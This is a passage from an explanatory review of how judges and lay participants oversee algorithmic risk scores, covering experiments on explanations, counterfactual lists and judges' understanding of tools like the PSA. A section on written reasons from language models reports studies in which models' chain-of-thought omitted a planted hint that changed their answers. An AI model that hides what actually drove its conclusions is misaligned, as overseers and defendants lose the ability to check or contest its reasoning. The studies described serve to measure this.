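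Cadets also paid more attention than the young members of the public to how well tested the adviser was. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described it as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training, while the members of the public barely distinguished between the two. A court would want its judges to respond to a local validation study as the cadets responded to this description. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not make anyone more accurate.

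Judges have taken part in many vignette experiments, in which researchers change one detail of a written case and see whether the decision changes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list studies of judges and jurors that found several familiar errors, including anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, and the base-rate fallacy, in which they neglect how common an outcome is. In a bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule that used only two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of participants.

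These studies examined how judges reason in general, not how well they check a risk tool. But both errors matter here, because a risk score is a number judges see before they decide, and its meaning depends on how many people with that score miss court. Legal experience does not appear to remove either error.

Experiments with lawyers and newer AI systems have often had other aims. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI made law students' work more efficient. That could free time for checking, but working faster does not necessarily help people notice more errors.

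### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested selective adherence in the Netherlands. Participants assessed a teacher using a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. The researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background.

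In one study, members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype, such as a forecast that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform poorly. This effect was similar whether the forecast came from an algorithm or an expert. The study found no automation bias, in that people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. This comparison cannot rule out automation bias in the broader sense of trusting an algorithm too much, since people may have trusted both too much.

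Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. They surveyed the civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

This is one of the few results in which professionals avoided an error that the public made. Professionals may learn more from a notorious failure in their own field than from a printed warning. But no one surveyed civil servants before the scandal, so they may never have shown the bias. They may also have guessed what the experiment was about and taken more care than they would at work.

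### Changing the advice instead of the person

A person and an algorithm together often do worse than the algorithm alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and the two combined. The combination did best in only 16 of the articles.

McLaughlin and Spiess think that designers are partly to blame, because they build a tool to predict well by itself without considering how people will respond. They split the loss from errors under a recommendation system into two parts: the loss if everyone followed the recommendations, and the amount people add or remove by departing from them. The best predictor minimises only the first part. A tool that is slightly less accurate overall could lead to better decisions if it is most accurate on the cases that people judge worst.

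In an online experiment, members of the public made 25 imaginary hiring decisions, with different groups getting recommendations from different algorithms. The best algorithm assumed that people would follow advice only when they were unsure. People who used it did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm alone.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) presents a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help. McLaughlin and Spiess report that holding back some of the advice made people rely more on the rest, and that doing so strategically made their predictions more accurate.

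These are some of the more encouraging laboratory results, and they came without any change to the participants' knowledge or motivation. Most courts instead put a score in every file. The gains may be modest, as they would have been in Dane County even under the best rule for when to show the printout. To decide well when to show a score, a court would also need to know in which kinds of case its judges make mistakes, which requires the same large sets of records as grading the judges.

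### Why the laboratory and the courts give different results

Laboratory participants often seem heavily influenced by scores, while judges override them freely. Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure influence. Green and Chen's participants gave the tool more weight than their own judgement, but when it raised their estimates, the increase was only about 7 percentage points. A change of that size would rarely turn a release into a detention, so an experiment that recorded only the final decision could have found the same people almost unaffected.

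The participants and their task also differ from those in court. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that online workers do not represent experts and that they make predictions instead of decisions. They have no reason to consider whether a young defendant deserves leniency or whether the jail is full, and they do not face the pressures on an elected judge. As Albright found in Kentucky, a recommendation may appeal to judges partly because it protects them from blame when a defendant commits a crime, and anonymous participants face no such blame.

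Private information, meaning facts the tool has not used, probably matters most. Participants in the two main experiments on risk prediction had little of it, so they were nearly always guessing when they departed from the tool's advice. In the mid-Atlantic bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, the better judges seemed to benefit from such information. Experiments without it can show people making good advice worse, but they give a skilled overseer hardly any chance to correct bad advice.

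Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laboratory profiles contain the same relevant facts in every case, whereas a judge has to deal with police reports, victims' statements and loosely written clinical assessments. Participants therefore avoid much of the noise that seems to mislead weaker judges, which would make people look better in the laboratory than in court. The lack of private information would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

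The Dutch experiment comes closest to the situation in which an overseer is most needed, because it gave professionals advice that conflicted with other evidence in front of them. However, the case concerned a teacher, and the conflict was easy to see. A judge given a wrong score may have to find the court record that contradicts it before noticing any conflict.

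## Whether explanations help reviewers find errors

An explanation might help a judge spot a wrong score by showing where to look for the mistake. Moore and colleagues argue that judges cannot weigh a recommendation fairly unless they understand how the system produced it. In the most direct test with real judges, Yacoby and colleagues watched eight of them work through PSA reports with counterfactual explanations.

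### Eight judges and a list of hypotheticals

Four of the judges sat in a Mountain state and four in the Southwest. They averaged about 16 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that already used the PSA. In a video call of about an hour, each judge read reports on invented defendants based on real cases from a county in Iowa. The judges thought aloud while choosing one of six options for each defendant, from A (release without conditions) to F (no release). After each choice, the screen showed a list of counterfactual explanations, and the judge could keep the first decision or change it.

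Yacoby and colleagues measured the distance between the real record x and an altered record x′ by counting changed facts. With f as the PSA and its grid, they listed every consistent record for which

d(x, x′) = 1 and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

In other words, they changed one fact at a time and kept the changes that moved the recommendation to another letter.

The judges' instructions used a fictional man, Jay McGrath, who was arrested for public intoxication at 23. He had missed at least two hearings in the past two years and had once served a sentence. The PSA and its grid put him at D.

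| Single change to McGrath's record | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | D: a meeting every two weeks |
| One recent missed hearing instead of two or more | B: one phone call a month |
| No past sentence to incarceration | C: one meeting a month |
| Aged 21 or 22 | E: electronic monitoring or home detention |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | F: no release |

According to the dates on his report, McGrath had turned 23 exactly one month before his arrest. If the police had arrested him five weeks earlier, the same record would have produced E. The researchers wanted to know whether judges who saw that such a small difference could change a recommendation would rely on it less, or would ask more questions about the fact that changed it.

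At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. One judge read that a defendant had one missed hearing instead of two and assumed that the record had just changed. Lists with changes in both directions caused more confusion because they seemed to give the same defendant two incompatible histories, and one judge declared an "impasse". Another judge wanted to know what the extra pending charge was, which would be a sensible question about a real defendant, but the PSA gives every pending charge the same points.

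A judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for an actual one might detain the defendant because of it. Yacoby and colleagues think this would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges went back to their original decisions. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?", and another felt "more firmly convinced I was right".

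The researchers gave the first four judges no advice on how to use the lists, to avoid steering them. For the other four, they added a live presentation of concrete uses, such as adjusting the recommendation for a defendant whose age was close to a cut-off, or discounting a missed hearing that had a good excuse. They also asked these judges to explain the lists back to them, and nearly all did so well. In the actual cases, these judges then made the same mistake as the first group, and largely ignored the lists once they had understood them.

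### Why the judges set the lists aside

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that the cause was legal training rather than weak statistics. Judges routinely reason with counterfactuals. In a negligence case they ask whether the victim would have escaped injury if the defendant had taken more care, and in a discrimination case whether the manager would have made the same decision about an employee of another race. These questions are about what happened in the dispute before the court. The list instead altered a past that the defendant could no longer change, to show something about the tool, and a judge trained to decide only about the person in the courtroom has no obvious use for a hypothetical version of that person.

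The study could not test this hypothesis because it had no comparison group of doctors or lay people. A simpler explanation is that the lists contained little evidence about whether a recommendation was wrong, so the judges lost little by ignoring them. Any tool with cut-offs will have some people close to them. If McGrath really missed both hearings, the recommendation for a man who missed one does not show that D is a mistake.

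One judge did see a use for the explanations. If a single change moved a recommendation several steps, say from B to E, this judge would ask someone to explain what was going on inside the PSA. But the judge's first worry was that the original recommendation might not be restrictive enough. Acting on that worry would mean imposing harsher conditions because the tool is unstable, although instability is not evidence that the defendant is dangerous.

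The same judge had a better idea, which was to use the list to decide which facts to ask about at the hearing. If an old missed court date was the main reason for the recommendation, and the lawyers could show that the defendant had since gone through treatment, the judge might give the missed date less weight. This only works if the lawyers at the hearing know something about the defendant's life.

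Eight interviews cannot show how common such ideas are. Even if three in ten judges would change decisions after seeing these lists, a random sample of eight would include none of them about 6 per cent of the time. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited the judges through direct approaches and referrals. The judges completed about 35 cases in total, saw only one design of the list and knew that their decisions would not send anyone to jail. The study shows how these judges reacted to counterfactuals, but the researchers planted no errors in the reports, so it did not measure how often judges find mistakes with or without counterfactuals.

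### Understanding a tool, trusting it and catching its mistakes

Larger experiments, mostly with members of the public, have measured three easily confused effects of explanations. An explanation may help people predict what the tool will do, lead them to follow it more often, or help them reject its wrong answers, which is what the law relies on overseers to do.

People can understand a tool better and still catch fewer of its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants who used models that worked in the same way. The experiments varied the number of facts in the model and whether participants could see how it reached its prediction. People who saw a clear model with few facts were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing a model's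 workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A PSA report that prints every factor and weight is a clear model with few facts, so this result is a reason not to assume that reviewers will catch errors in a score because they can see how it was calculated.

Explanations can also raise accuracy by raising trust, without helping anyone spot an error. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an experiment in which online workers had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Unaided workers were right 51.1 per cent of the time, which is about chance, while the tool was right 87 per cent of the time. Workers who saw the tool's answer reached 61.9 per cent, and those who also saw a heatmap shading the ten words that weighed most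 in its calculation reached 72.5 per cent.

This gain seems to have come mainly from the heatmap making workers follow a tool that was much better than they were. Workers with the heatmap followed the tool 78.7 per cent of the time. Together, the figures imply that they overrode about 26 per cent of its wrong answers and about 21 per cent of its right ones. Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between how often this group followed right and wrong answers. The workers made 27 or 28 errors per 100 reviews, while copying the tool would have left 13.

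Simply stating the tool's accuracy had a similar effect. Workers who saw the tool's answer and a note that it was about 87 per cent accurate reached 74.6 per cent accuracy, slightly more than those with the heatmap. Even a false note that the tool was only 50 per cent accurate made people follow it more than no note at all. This stopped when the note added that the tool was right "5 out of 10 times", so a court that prints accuracy figures on a report would do well to express them as counts.

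Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also noticed that explanations had improved people's results in a series of earlier studies, but that the AI was so much better than the people that copying it would have improved their results further. They therefore chose tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that blind agreement would gain people little. More than 1,600 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test.

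The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone. In the beer and logic tasks, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

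People liked some of these explanations anyway. In the beer task, one group saw highlights chosen by a person, with counter-evidence added whenever the AI was unsure, and 70 per cent of them found the AI helpful. Among those who saw only the AI's confidence, 57 per cent did. A survey could easily find that judges also consider explanations useful, but that would not show that they catch more errors.

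In a more recent experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a hard question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. They could respond at each stage. The table compares the percentage of correct answers in the three experiments. For the beer reviews, the middle column includes the AI's confidence figure.

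| Experiment | Person alone | With the tool's answer | With an explanation too | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, hotel reviews | 51.1 | 61.9 | 72.5 | 87 |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | 82 | 89 | 88 | 84 |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 37.0 | 49.8 | 48.8 | about 76 |

Explanations raised accuracy substantially only for the hotel reviews. In the last experiment the tool was also far more accurate than the people, so an explanation that persuaded them to follow it should have helped. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Perhaps people who had just rejected the AI's answer did not want to change their minds a minute later. An overseer who feels more confident after reading an explanation may therefore be no more accurate.

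Fluent text may make this worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared showing people an AI's predictions alone with adding explanations from a language model. People followed the AI more often when they saw explanations, and much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, and the most persuasive version of the explanations slowed them down considerably. The breakdown by right and wrong predictions comes from an exploratory analysis, but it matches what Bansal and colleagues found with simpler explanations.

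### Explanations of pretrial scores

Two experiments used pretrial data, again with lay people instead of judges. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a risk estimate for defendants and for loan applicants. For each defendant, they calculated how much each fact, such as age or a previous missed hearing, raised or lowered the estimate. Some ways of presenting the estimate improved predictions, but participants did not judge the tool's accuracy well or rely on it more when it was performing better under any of them.

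Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, note that neither explanations nor feedback had improved performance in Green and Chen's study. They ran a larger test of explanations alone. Their 559 participants each rated 30 real defendants from Florida on a scale from 0 to 10, with help from a tool that had an AUC of 0.68. Some saw only the tool's score. Others also saw either which facts had raised or lowered it, or three altered versions of the defendant that would have moved the score across the high-risk threshold. The researchers also varied the amount of detail in the explanations, for instance by showing every fact in order of importance or only the most influential one in each direction.

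Different explanations helped participants with different tasks, such as judging the tool's accuracy or its fairness. None improved all three of the qualities measured in people's predictions: accuracy, fairness and reliability. The participants had no legal training, so lawyers' habits are unlikely to be the only reason counterfactual explanations help less than hoped.

### What reviews of many experiments add

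The result of a single experiment may depend on an odd task or a poor display, so averages across many experiments are useful. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies in which people sorted cases into categories. People given an AI's answer and an explanation did better than people with no help by about half a standard deviation, but that difference includes the benefit of the answer itself. They did only 0.09 of a standard deviation better than people who saw the AI's answer alone, in a comparison with 7,706 participants.

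If performance follows a bell curve, this means that an average person with an explanation would outperform about 54 per cent of people without one. That figure may be too high, because when Haag rated how well each study guarded against bias, the weakest studies reported the largest gains. In the most careful studies the gain was 0.05, which chance could explain. For counterfactual explanations the estimate was −0.02, with a margin of error wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm.

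Haag suggests that an explanation works only when its form suits the task. A hypothetical may help someone exploring how a system behaves, but it requires extra mental work from someone who only has to classify a case correctly. A judge with a few minutes for each defendant is doing something much closer to classification.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers. This does not show that explanations help people find the AI's errors, because they measured the gain over people working alone, and that gain would also rise if explanations simply made people follow a stronger AI more often. They also compared experiments that may have differed in many other ways, and they treat the result as exploratory. Their review leaves out simple predictive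 models and rule-based aids, so it does not cover tools like the PSA.

In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse on average than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review of 106 experiments by the same team, found the same result for mostly older systems.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 10 of the 74 studies in that 2024 review told participants the right answer after each case. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far people with AI explanations performed above or below the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

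| Condition | Results combined | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how much to trust the AI. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference, which is consistent with a small experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which feedback alone changed almost nothing. Their conclusion about explanations is plausible, because a heatmap that highlights the word "my" is useless until a person has seen, over many cases, whether the tool is right when it relies on that word.

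The evidence for it is thin, though. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so participants in the studies with feedback may have done better for unrelated reasons. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for example, participants learned the right answer after every review, and they did better than either the person or the AI alone whether or not they saw explanations.

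Courts would also struggle to recreate the favourable conditions. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from prompt, accurate feedback but badly from late or noisy feedback. In bail cases, feedback comes late, and there is none for defendants who are detained.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

An explanation is more likely to expose an error when it points the reader to a source outside the tool that can settle the matter. For example, a clerk can look up a missed hearing if the PSA entry gives its date and case number, and a judge can read paragraph 14 of a witness statement if a summary cites it. The shaded words in a hotel review didn't help in this way, because a worker who doubted the tool's answer had no booking record to check.

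Even a narrow check of this kind can do better than the reviewer in the earlier worked example, who at best cut a tool's errors from 20 in 100 to 18. Suppose that 3 of the 20 errors come from hearings entered against the wrong person, and that a clerk checks the hearing entries against court records. If the clerk overrides the tool only when the record contradicts the report, the errors fall to 17. The clerk has a hit rate of only 15 per cent but raises almost no false alarms.

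Counterfactual lists could make such checks even quicker. McGrath's record included an older missed hearing as well as the recent ones, but his list omits the older one because removing it alone would have left him at D. A pretrial officer with time for one check should therefore look up the recent hearings, because correcting an error there could move him from fortnightly meetings to a monthly phone call. This use of the lists is close to what the one interested judge had in mind, and it suits the officer who prepares the report better than the judge who receives it.

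The person best placed to check an explanation may be the defendant, who usually knows whether a missed hearing was theirs and why they missed it. Moore and colleagues argue that defendants and their lawyers need to know what data the system used and how it reached its recommendation, because otherwise they cannot contest it. That argument holds even if explanations don't make judges more accurate. In the experiments on pretrial scores, participants worked alone from a fixed profile and could not look up a record or ask a lawyer, so we cannot tell from these experiments how much an explanation would help in a hearing with two sides.

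An explanation that reviewers are able to check can still mislead them. The written arguments in the logic test were one or two sentences long, and a careful reader could have tested each step. But the researchers had written the best argument they could for wrong answers as well as right ones, and people found the arguments for wrong answers convincing. Agreeing with such an argument takes much less work than checking it properly, which takes about as much work as answering the question from scratch.

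In a pilot study for the beer task, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both possible answers. People were less inclined to follow the AI's mistakes than when they saw only the evidence for its answer, but they also gained less when the AI was right. Showing both sides only when the AI was unsure moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Courts already have a way to present both sides, since a defence lawyer can answer a prosecutor who relies on the score, provided both have seen what went into it.

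People also catch errors more easily when they would not make those errors themselves. The book reviews were the exception in Bansal and colleagues' results, because explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy in that task by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and the researchers think participants noticed some obvious blunders and became more careful. The equivalent in court would be a report that lists a prison sentence for someone who was a child at the time, whereas a risk estimate that is ten points too high has no such visible flaw.

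The timing of explanations may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) builds on earlier findings that people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without examining its logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when a person's trust in the AI is low, to counter unjustified distrust without encouraging blind agreement. A court would need to measure a judge's trust from case to case, which is hard to imagine in a bail hearing.

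### Whether the explanation is faithful

So far the explanations have mostly come from simple tools or from the researchers themselves. For a more complex model, developers often use a separate method that analyzes the model from outside and explains its output afterwards. Two such methods can explain the same output differently, even when both work as intended.

Suppose a tool rates a defendant as high risk if he has missed a hearing or has another case open, and both are true of this defendant. The table shows what three reasonable methods would report.

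| What the method calculates | Missed hearing | Open case |
|---|---|---|
| Whether removing this fact alone would change the rating | No | No |
| Whether this fact alone would produce the rating | Yes | Yes |
| This fact's average share of the credit | Half | Half |

The last row comes from adding the facts to a clean record one at a time. Whichever fact comes first changes the rating and gets all the credit, and the other gets none. Averaged over the two possible orders, each gets half. Ibrahim and colleagues used SHAP, a method of this family, to produce their lists of influential facts. A defence lawyer who saw only the top row might conclude that the missed hearing did not matter, while a prosecutor with the middle row could argue that it was enough by itself to change the rating. Both would be describing the tool correctly, because each method measures something different, and a one-page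 report is unlikely to specify which measure it used.

An explanation generated after a prediction can also look sound even when the model is flawed. Some methods fit a simple formula that approximates the model's behavior in cases similar to the one at hand. If the model relies on something it should ignore, such as a quirk in how one police department records arrests, the formula may attribute that influence to acceptable factors correlated with it, such as age or past convictions. The reviewer would then see sensible reasons that the prediction did not depend on.

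Readers are not good at noticing when an explanation is uninformative. Lai and Tan gave some workers a fake heatmap, which shaded words at random. These workers followed the tool 73.4 per cent of the time, significantly more than workers who saw its answer with no shading. The real heatmap raised the figure to 78.7 per cent, so its content had some effect, but much of its influence came from the mere presence of shading.

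The PSA's points avoid this problem, but a score can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful. If a database lists someone else's missed hearing under McGrath's name, the report will accurately show that the missed hearing raised his score.

### Written reasons from language models

The reasons language models give are harder to test for faithfulness. Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before giving the user a shorter answer. Either text might leave out what led to the conclusion.

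Researchers test this by planting a hint. The version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) works in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, with an added line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, chosen at random.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option.
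4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor.

If only the hint changed, a switch to the hinted option is good evidence that the hint affected the model's answer, although its answers also vary somewhat at random. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes earlier findings that a hint can shift a model's answers even when the hint doesn't appear in its reasoning.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the largest of these measurements, covering 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model with public weights. The table shows where the hint appeared.

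| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the working and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the working only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A reader who saw only the answer would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. A reader who also saw the working would have found some reference to the hint in about 88 per cent. In the rest, roughly one in eight, neither text would have given the reader any reason to suspect an outside influence. The working is therefore well worth keeping for an auditor, but the test looked for key words, so it could have counted references to the hint that didn't disclose that the model had followed it.

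*Lie to Me* (2026) found similar omissions across several families of models, with large differences between families. In every family, models acknowledged hints that worked through social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for courts because case files are full of confident opinions from police officers, prosecutors and experts. Suppose a model drafts reasons for detaining someone after reading a file in which an officer calls him "certain to run". The draft might accurately cite his missed hearing and lack of a fixed address but omit the officer's remark, even though that remark was decisive.

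These results may not prove that the written reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. A short text cannot include everything that affected an answer, and the steps it does include may have played a real part. The missing address may have mattered too. The difference between an incomplete account and a false one is important to a scientist studying how a model works, but less so to a defendant, who cannot contest the officer's remark if nothing shows that it affected the result.

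These experiments used test questions with a planted hint, not court files, and some of the models were small and are long outdated, so the omission rates can't be applied to a court's drafting software. A court's technical staff could still use the method by running the model many times with and without the officer's remark in the file and comparing the conclusions. *Thought Branches* uses repeated runs in a similar way, restarting a model at different points in its reasoning to find where a hint takes effect. Such testing belongs in a system-level audit, because no judge would have time to do it between two hearings.

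### What the reviewer still has to find out

For a points-based tool, a good explanation gives a reviewer some knowledge. From McGrath's report and list, a judge can learn that D depends on his recent missed hearings, past sentence, age and lack of another open case, and can see which of these entries would be worth checking.

The same page doesn't show whether the missed hearings were really McGrath's. To find out, the judge has to check a court record or ask McGrath. His lawyer may know that he missed one of them because he was in hospital, a reason that no version of the PSA would take into account. The page also doesn't show how many people with his scores miss court in that county, or whether fortnightly meetings are a sensible response to a man arrested for being drunk in public.

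A language model's written reasons give the reviewer less to start from, because they may not even list every factor that mattered. A judge can check whether each stated fact is in the file and whether the facts support the conclusion, as an appeal court would when reviewing another judge's decision. Reasons that pass this check may be good enough for the judge to adopt as their own, but they are not evidence of how the model reached its conclusion or whether it would treat the next defendant the same way.

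## What judges and court staff know and say they do

A judge who had studied a tool could supply some of what its report leaves out, such as how many people with a given score miss court. Researchers have mostly relied on surveys and interviews to learn what judges and pretrial officers know about these tools and how they use them. In one state, most of the judges who answered a questionnaire said they were familiar with their tool. In another, a researcher interviewed judges at length and found that nearly all of them misunderstood something about theirs.

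### How well judges know their own court's tool

For *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) surveyed Virginia's circuit court judges about the state's tool that recommends alternatives to prison or jail for some people convicted of drug and property offences. The judges had been using the tool for up to 15 years. Garrett and Monahan posted an anonymous questionnaire to all 161 judges between November 2017 and January 2018, and 85 replied.

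About eight in ten said they were familiar or very familiar with the tool. About half said they always or almost always considered its result, and another third usually did. To judge the risk of reoffending, about half relied equally on the tool and their own experience, and about a third relied mainly on experience.

Judges who are interested in a tool are probably more likely to answer questions about it. The share of all judges in the state who are familiar with the tool could be anywhere from about 42 per cent, if none of the judges who did not reply were familiar with it, to about 89 per cent, if all of them were.

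The questionnaire did not test judges' knowledge or ask whether they wanted training, though they had received very little. New judges saw a 26-slide presentation with two slides about the tool, which briefly explained what it was and noted that following it was optional.

Interviews can reveal mistakes that a question about familiarity would miss. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in July 2020. The tool estimates the risk of a new conviction within three years of release, but judges do not see the estimate. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", which advises the judge to order a background report on the defendant. If the risk is in between, the form shows "NA".

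Thirteen of the 15 judges held at least one false belief about the tool. Some thought it showed them risk scores, covered drink-driving cases or required them to do something to produce a result. One judge did not believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Pruss had approached 86 judges and suspects that those who agreed to talk knew more than most. Some who declined cited their ignorance of the tool as a reason.

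Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had promised six months of training, but its information campaign coincided with the start of the pandemic and largely failed. One judge talked to Pruss while logged in to a judicial education session by video, which an attendance record would presumably still have shown as training.

The form also used the same two words for the people least likely to reoffend and those most likely to, so judges could not tell which group a defendant was in, which was what they most needed to know. One judge told Pruss that the words might make people wonder how dangerous the defendant was. The commission had removed the scores after critics argued that the tool would reinforce racial bias, and this left judges with almost nothing to check.

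Better knowledge might not have made judges use this tool. Their most common reason for ignoring it was that they found it unhelpful. They had settled habits about when to order background reports, and in many counties they could learn little from a report that they could not learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, which might keep a low-risk person in jail for longer. Four of the judges knew a good deal about risk tools and supported them, but only one of them regularly consulted this tool. Robson (2024), in *Risk Roulette*, similarly criticizes research on pretrial tools for often focusing on judges' personal characteristics and attitudes and leaving out the laws and procedures that shape what they can do with a score.

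### What a score predicts and how often it is wrong

For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021) interviewed judges in three cities that were among the first to adopt the PSA. The paper does not give the number interviewed. The judges wanted to know how researchers had built the tool, where its recommendations came from and how often it was wrong.

One judge's remark shows why that information matters. The judge found it hard to accept releasing a person accused of burglary when data from a million cases "say that this person isn't coming back with another burglary". No PSA score guarantees that, and a judge who thinks a low score does may lose faith in the tool the first time a low-scoring defendant is arrested again.

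Another judge estimated that judges are right 50 per cent of the time, the tool about 60 per cent, and the two together about 80 per cent. The interviewers did not measure these rates, and the Dane County trial detected no such gain.

Judges have long had trouble with error rates. In *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 American state judges about the tests that the US Supreme Court had set for scientific evidence. Only 4 per cent showed a clear understanding of error rates, and only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. The survey is 25 years old, and a judge who cannot define an error rate might still use one sensibly if a report stated it plainly. DeMichele and colleagues describe later experiments by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, which found that trial judges rely on intuition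 about as much as other professionals do, including doctors and engineers.

The wording of a result also affects how people read it. Garrett and Monahan cite *Same Score, Different Message* (2014), in which Varela and colleagues gave 211 people reporting for jury duty a description of a sex offender and his risk score. People rated the high-scoring offender as more dangerous than the low-scoring one when the score came with a label such as "high risk", but did not clearly distinguish between the two when it came as a reoffending rate. Moore and colleagues note that labels can also lead people to overestimate the risk. If a court shows only a label, people may therefore react strongly to it without knowing the number behind it.

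Judges disagree about what they want to see. One of the Pennsylvania judges wanted the words "high, moderate, or low", while another asked to see the calculation. A PSA judge thought it would help to see how often people with the same score succeed, but did not want the probability that a defendant would fail. For the shoplifting defendant, that would mean replacing "35 per cent miss a hearing" with "65 per cent attend every hearing". The two figures give the same information, but the second may make release sound safer, and printing both would avoid having to choose between them.

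### What the score already counts and who chose the recommendation

Judges often explain an override by pointing to something the tool leaves out. The PSA judges mentioned mental illness, weapons and a victim's fear, none of which the PSA takes into account. But they also said they looked for repeated missed hearings and previous violence, which the PSA already includes. They may have used these facts only to understand the score, but if they added them to it, they were counting them twice, as participants did in Green and Chen's experiment.

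For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who heard pretrial cases in four large courts in 2022 and 2023. He also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. A judge he calls Garcia said she had set aside the high risk score of a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score came from a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a defendant with a low score because the case involved a high-capacity gun magazine.

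In the first case, Garcia gave less weight to facts that the tool had already counted, and in the second she considered a fact that it left out. The first adjustment could improve on the score only if the tool gives too much weight to old convictions, and the second only if the magazine really signals higher risk. Interviewing her cannot show whether either is true, and she had no obvious way to find out from her own cases.

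Another judge, whom Esthappan calls Brown, said he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it. That is roughly what an overseer is meant to do under the law. But Brown also said the score was most useful when he had just rushed into court and had no time to read the file, which is when he was least able to check it.

Some disagreements with a tool are about local policy. One PSA judge complained that the tool recommended against releasing people who repeatedly came to court for public nuisance offences, because they scored as very high risk. She thought this was counterproductive. The prediction may well have been right, since judges described such people as likely to miss court. She was objecting to the local grid, which at that time could recommend detention. If a judge thinks the recommendation comes from the statistics, she can only override it one case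 at a time. Knowing that local officials wrote the grid lets her ask them to change it, which would help every such defendant.

### Officers who change the report first

A judge who fully understands a tool can still be misled if someone has altered the report. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, 26 across 11 states and 48 in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Most of the interviewees worked for pretrial agencies, which calculate the scores.

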